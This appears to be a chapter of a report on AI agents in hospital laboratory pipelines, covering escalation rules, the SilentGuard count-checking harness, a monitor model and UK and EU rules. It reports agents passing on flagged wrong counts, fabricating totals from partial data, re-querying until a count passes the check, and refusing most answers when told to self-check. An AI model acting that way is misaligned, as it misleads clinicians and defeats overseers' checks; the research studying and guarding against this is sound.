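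| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | 9 | 7 | 3 | 189 |
| Incomplete collection of patient-reported data | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 |

The two failures are equally severe, and data loss is slightly more frequent, but data loss gets less than half the priority because the experts considered it easy to notice. That is reasonable for a crashed disk, but a silent skip is much harder to notice. With a detection score of 8, the priority score for data loss would rise to 504. A hospital that copied the original rating would give silent loss too little attention.

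Multiplying the scores can also rank a dangerous failure below a much milder one. Suppose the hospital gives a complete loss of the laboratory connection a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 1, because an error appears at once. The product is 20. Unreadable vitamin D results might score 2, 8 and 2, for a product of 32. Risk priority numbers can help a hospital choose which checks to build, but when something fails during a run, the response should depend first on severity.

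### A rule for the hospital

A better rule for the running example would consider severity, source and the time available. The pipeline would go through these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Could the fault have changed results that look sound? If patient numbers have shifted by one row, for example, the program halts the run and calls the laboratory and an engineer.
2. Could a missing result be critical? The program releases the other results with a stated gap and calls someone who can read the originals. The deadline depends on how soon such a patient might need treatment.
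3. Has a source lost all or most of its results? The program releases the rest and asks an engineer to look into it the same day.
4. If none of these applies, the program quarantines the failed results and includes them in the daily report.

The intensive-care results meet the second condition on the first day. The unreadable vitamin D results would meet the third condition if the clinic had lost all of them. Otherwise, they go into the report.

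Releasing the list does not make every statement based on it safe. If a manager asks how many critical results there were over the 25 days, the agent can answer 400 to 600 but should not answer 400, because any of the 200 unread results could be critical. It should also not tell a doctor that an intensive-care patient had no critical result while that patient's result is in quarantine. Declining to answer and saying that the answer cannot be determined is called abstention.

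### What an escalation message needs

Escalation means passing a failure to someone with the authority and information to resolve it. It failed in two earlier cases: Wu's "HTTP 502" message no longer included the cause, and nobody at the VA hospital knew to read the unknown queue. A useful message would identify the missing records, the cause, the patients affected and the steps already taken. It would also name one person who must act and give a deadline:

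```
To: duty biochemist       Copy: nurse in charge, intensive care
Sent: 09:10               Act by: 09:40

MISSING   8 of today's 400 results have not been checked for
          critical values. On a usual day about 4 of them are critical.
CAUSE     The intensive-care analyser sent its values as text,
          such as "6.9 mmol/L".
PATIENTS  7 intensive-care patients. Names and result numbers attached.
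TRIED     One retry, with the same outcome. The other 392 results were
          read, and the wards have the 16 critical ones.
ACTION    Read the 8 values in the laboratory system and phone any
          critical ones to the ward. Then confirm here.
IF NO REPLY BY 09:25, the system phones the on-call consultant.
```

The duty biochemist can open the original results, which an engineer might not be allowed to do. The last line covers the case where nobody reads the message. The engineer needs a separate message with the software version and the line of code that failed, but no patient names.

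Some failures may also affect other hospitals that use the same software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* advises organisations to report safety incidents to the manufacturer, the body that commissioned the service and the national system for recording patient safety events.

### SilentGuard and the count identity

These rules work only if the program has detected the gap. When a service returns a wrong count with a success status, something has to expose the error and stop the agent from passing the count on. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard to do both. It runs in the harness, so checking whether a result is reliable is not left to the model.

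For counts, SilentGuard relies on an invariant, a relation that must hold if the service works correctly. Suppose an agent asks for records that meet several conditions, and call the full set of conditions F. Let C be the last condition and G the others. If N is the number of records the service reports, then:

```
N(G and C) + N(G and not C) = N(G)
```

For example, say the laboratory has 90 potassium results today, 7 of them from intensive care. An agent asks for the number of potassium results from intensive care, and the harness sends two more queries to check the answer:

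| Query | Working service | Service that ignores the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium, from intensive care | 7 | 90 |
| Potassium, not from intensive care | 83 | 90 |
| Sum of the two | 90 | 180 |
| All potassium results | 90 | 90 |

The wrong reply of 90 does not look suspicious on its own, but it fails the test because it does not equal 180. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition, so a query with three conditions needs six extra queries.

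If the numbers don't add up, the harness resends the original request once. If they still don't, it removes the count from the reply and tells the agent to try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. If the agent reports an unverified number anyway, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness itself answers "cannot be determined".

SilentGuard withholds a value only when a reply fails a check that a correctly working service would, in principle, always pass. It also uses checks learned from earlier replies, such as the usual type or range of a field. A correct but unusual reply can fail these learned checks, so when one fails, the harness leaves the value visible and adds a warning.

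### Warnings, permission and enforcement

The main test had 36 tasks, each asking how many of 400 invented catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a count. The researchers planted six types of fault, such as ignoring a filter, reading "and" as "or" or reporting at most 5 records. Retrying did not clear a fault. Seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, did every task twice with each fault and twice with no fault.

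The table gives the average results. The first three columns of figures cover runs with a fault, and the last covers runs without one.

| Arrangement | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Prompt urging caution and allowing abstention | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Second model sees the check and advises | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
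| Warning that the check failed | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Second model sees the check and can block | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

A warning alone hardly helped. The agents evidently noticed it, since 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning and their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43. When the second model flagged a count as suspect, the agents still reported that count 77.4% of the time.

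Permission to abstain was very effective, but only with evidence. Its effect varied widely between models, with 0% to 59% of answers still wrong. With SilentGuard, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers.

The second model also needs evidence to block counts effectively. When it could block a count but was not given the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. Hiding the suspect number matters too. When a version of the harness left it visible but accepted only verified counts, 8.8% of answers were wrong, often because agents kept changing the query until some other count passed the check.

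Three GPT-5.6 models also took the test:

| Result | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with a fault, no protection | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Wrong with a fault, warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong with a fault, warning and permission | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Wrong with a fault, SilentGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Correct without a fault, no protection | 98.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% |
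| Correct without a fault, warning and permission | 86.1% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Correct without a fault, SilentGuard | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.8% |

Sol responded best to a warning, while Luna did slightly worse with one, so a hospital can't assume that a warning that works with one model will work with its replacement. Telling the three models to run the check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5% on average, but it also reduced correct answers on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer.

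Dip and colleagues wrote down 39 predictions for the planned experiments and published the 13 that failed. They added the GPT-5.6 runs later without predictions, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs, so outsiders can't check those figures as closely.

### The price in unanswered questions

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. When a fault was present, the agents gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Many of the lost correct answers probably came from one type of fault, in which the service ignored the word "not". With that fault, the original count could be right even though the extra query failed.

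How much this costs depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of all calls were faulty, the researchers' figures imply roughly these outcomes for 1,000 tasks:

| | No protection | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 680 | 645 |
| Wrong answers | 220 | 20 |
| No answer | 100 | 335 |

The user would lose about 35 correct answers and avoid about 200 wrong ones. For a list of patients who may need urgent treatment, that seems worthwhile, as long as somebody follows up on the unanswered questions.

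Agents can recover if they learn what was wrong with their request. In a test on nine real public services, researchers misnamed one filter in the documentation. The open models answered 3.5% of the questions correctly without protection and 69.5% with SilentGuard. Most of the gain came from a check that rejects any filter name the service has not published. Used alone, that check left 21.0% of answers wrong, about the same as the full system's 21.3%.

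The researchers also tried letting the harness repair a failed count by calculating it another way. The repair raised correct answers to 57.3% on the faults they had designed it for. They then wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model. The repair version returned 102 wrong counts, 49 of them marked as verified, while SilentGuard returned 53. A hospital that lets software repair the hospital's data would have the same problem, because staff have little reason to question a result marked as verified.

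### Faults that SilentGuard cannot see

All 53 of those wrong counts came from faults that kept the count identity true. For example, a service that searches for "potassium" but also counts tests whose names only begin with that word makes the same mistake in every query, so the sums still match. The researchers built a service that falsified its counts consistently, and the full check caught only 2.8% of its wrong answers. SilentGuard also can't check a condition that the agent forgot to include.

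For the hospital, the outcome would depend on where the 200 results disappeared. Suppose an agent asks a database for the number of critical results:

| Query | Loop dropped the 200 rows before storage | Database kept 200 rows without a value |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 400 | 400 |
| Not critical | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| Sum | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| All results | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If the silent loop filled the database, the numbers would add up and SilentGuard would release the wrong count of 400, because it could find the gap only with the laboratory's own list. If the database kept the rows with empty values, the check would fail, because in SQL an empty value is neither critical nor "not critical". Dip and colleagues treat empty values as a limitation, since the identity holds only if every record either meets a condition or does not. A third query for rows without a value would make the sum match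 again and give the hospital the exact number of results to look for.

SilentGuard also works poorly on faults that soon clear. In another benchmark, half of the silent faults affected only the first call. When every request was sent twice, 60.4% of runs with these brief faults succeeded, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. But sending every request twice also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

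### A monitor that checks the agent's answer

Kaynar and colleagues instead used a second, stronger model to monitor the agent. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the stated values appear in any tool result and recalculates sums and averages from the rows the agent received. The monitor then checks whether the agent has answered the right question. If an answer fails, the agent may revise it once.

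An earlier version asked the monitor whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the checking into code.

The monitor helped overall, as did a short honesty instruction that told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Neither did much about partial data.

| | No intervention | Honesty instruction | Monitor |
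|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all faults | 45.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated answers, all faults | 17.3% | 13.7% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated answers, partial data | 38.3% | 40% | 32.1% |

The instruction worked best when the agent received an explicit error. When permission was refused, for instance, the instruction reduced fabricated answers from 15% to 6%. But an agent that receives half a table and adds up those rows has no indication that it is breaking the instruction.

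The monitor starts supervising only after an error, and a shortened table does not produce one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. Recalculating totals from the same incomplete rows did not help either, and the code checks alone left fabrication on partial data at 40.7%.

SilentGuard can catch some faults of this kind because it sends new queries instead of checking the agent's answer against data the agent already has. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the tasks, models and faults differed.

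### Harm from halts and frequent alerts

Withholding and escalating can also harm patients, because a halt keeps sound results from the wards too. The late tracing of COVID-19 cases in England shows how much harm a delay of even a few days can do, and a deliberate halt delays information just as an accidental one does. The hospital's rule therefore halts the run only when the fault may have damaged the other results. Otherwise, it delays only the results that nobody has been able to read.

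Frequent alerts cause a different problem called alert fatigue, in which staff who receive many irrelevant alerts get used to dismissing them. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review of 17 papers, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding an alert is often the right decision, so these figures don't measure harm, but they do mean that a hospital can't count on an alert to change what staff do.

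The hospital can reduce the burden on staff by sending one message about 8 results instead of 8 messages, and by leaving unreadable vitamin D results for the daily report. About half of the unread intensive-care results are critical, so staff who follow up the urgent message would find a patient in danger on most days and would have good reason to keep reading it. But if the same message arrives every morning for 25 days, an engineer has failed to repair the conversion, and raising the alert threshold would only hide that failure.

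The evidence for separating checks that are certain from checks that can err is weaker than it appears. On 80 multi-step tasks, Dip and colleagues compared withholding a value that failed a learned check with only adding a warning to it. Agents succeeded in 32.1% of runs with withholding and 33.5% with warnings, a small difference. None of these experiments measured patient outcomes, so a hospital would have to track its own figures, such as how quickly staff respond and how many messages lead to treatment.

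### What the rules require

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a manufacturer must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and have a clinical safety officer review them. At the hospital, the hazard log could include "the agent omits results whose values are text" and list the reconciliation check and the escalation rule as safeguards.

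NHS sources describe the legal force of the standards differently. The same NHS page describes compliance with DCB0160 as mandatory for NHS organisations, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. A stronger duty to comply came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has also allowed such duties to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers.

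Those revisions are still to come. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the standards mandatory but found gaps in their coverage of three areas that matter for silent failures: AI, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after installation. A public consultation on both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

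Separate rules for AI are also planned. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes recommendations for the UK, and Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44. They include staged authorisation and closer monitoring of products already in use.

The international guideline for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), which took effect in the EU in July 2025, is more specific about lost records. Its section on data transfer calls for documenting transfers and, where appropriate, reconciling the data to avoid loss and unintended changes. A research team that uses an agent to move laboratory results into a trial database therefore has reason to compare the records in the database with those in the source.

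The EU AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires them to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard its output or stop it. The hospital could not find its missing results from a log of only the start and end of each run, so it would also need to log an outcome for each result.

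These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product laws, including those on medical devices. Whether the hospital's pipeline would count as high-risk depends on its classification, which is still under discussion. Arnold & Porter report that the trade association MedTech Europe sees legal uncertainty in the draft guidelines for devices that combine AI with fixed rules. A pipeline with both an agent and ordinary code combines the two.
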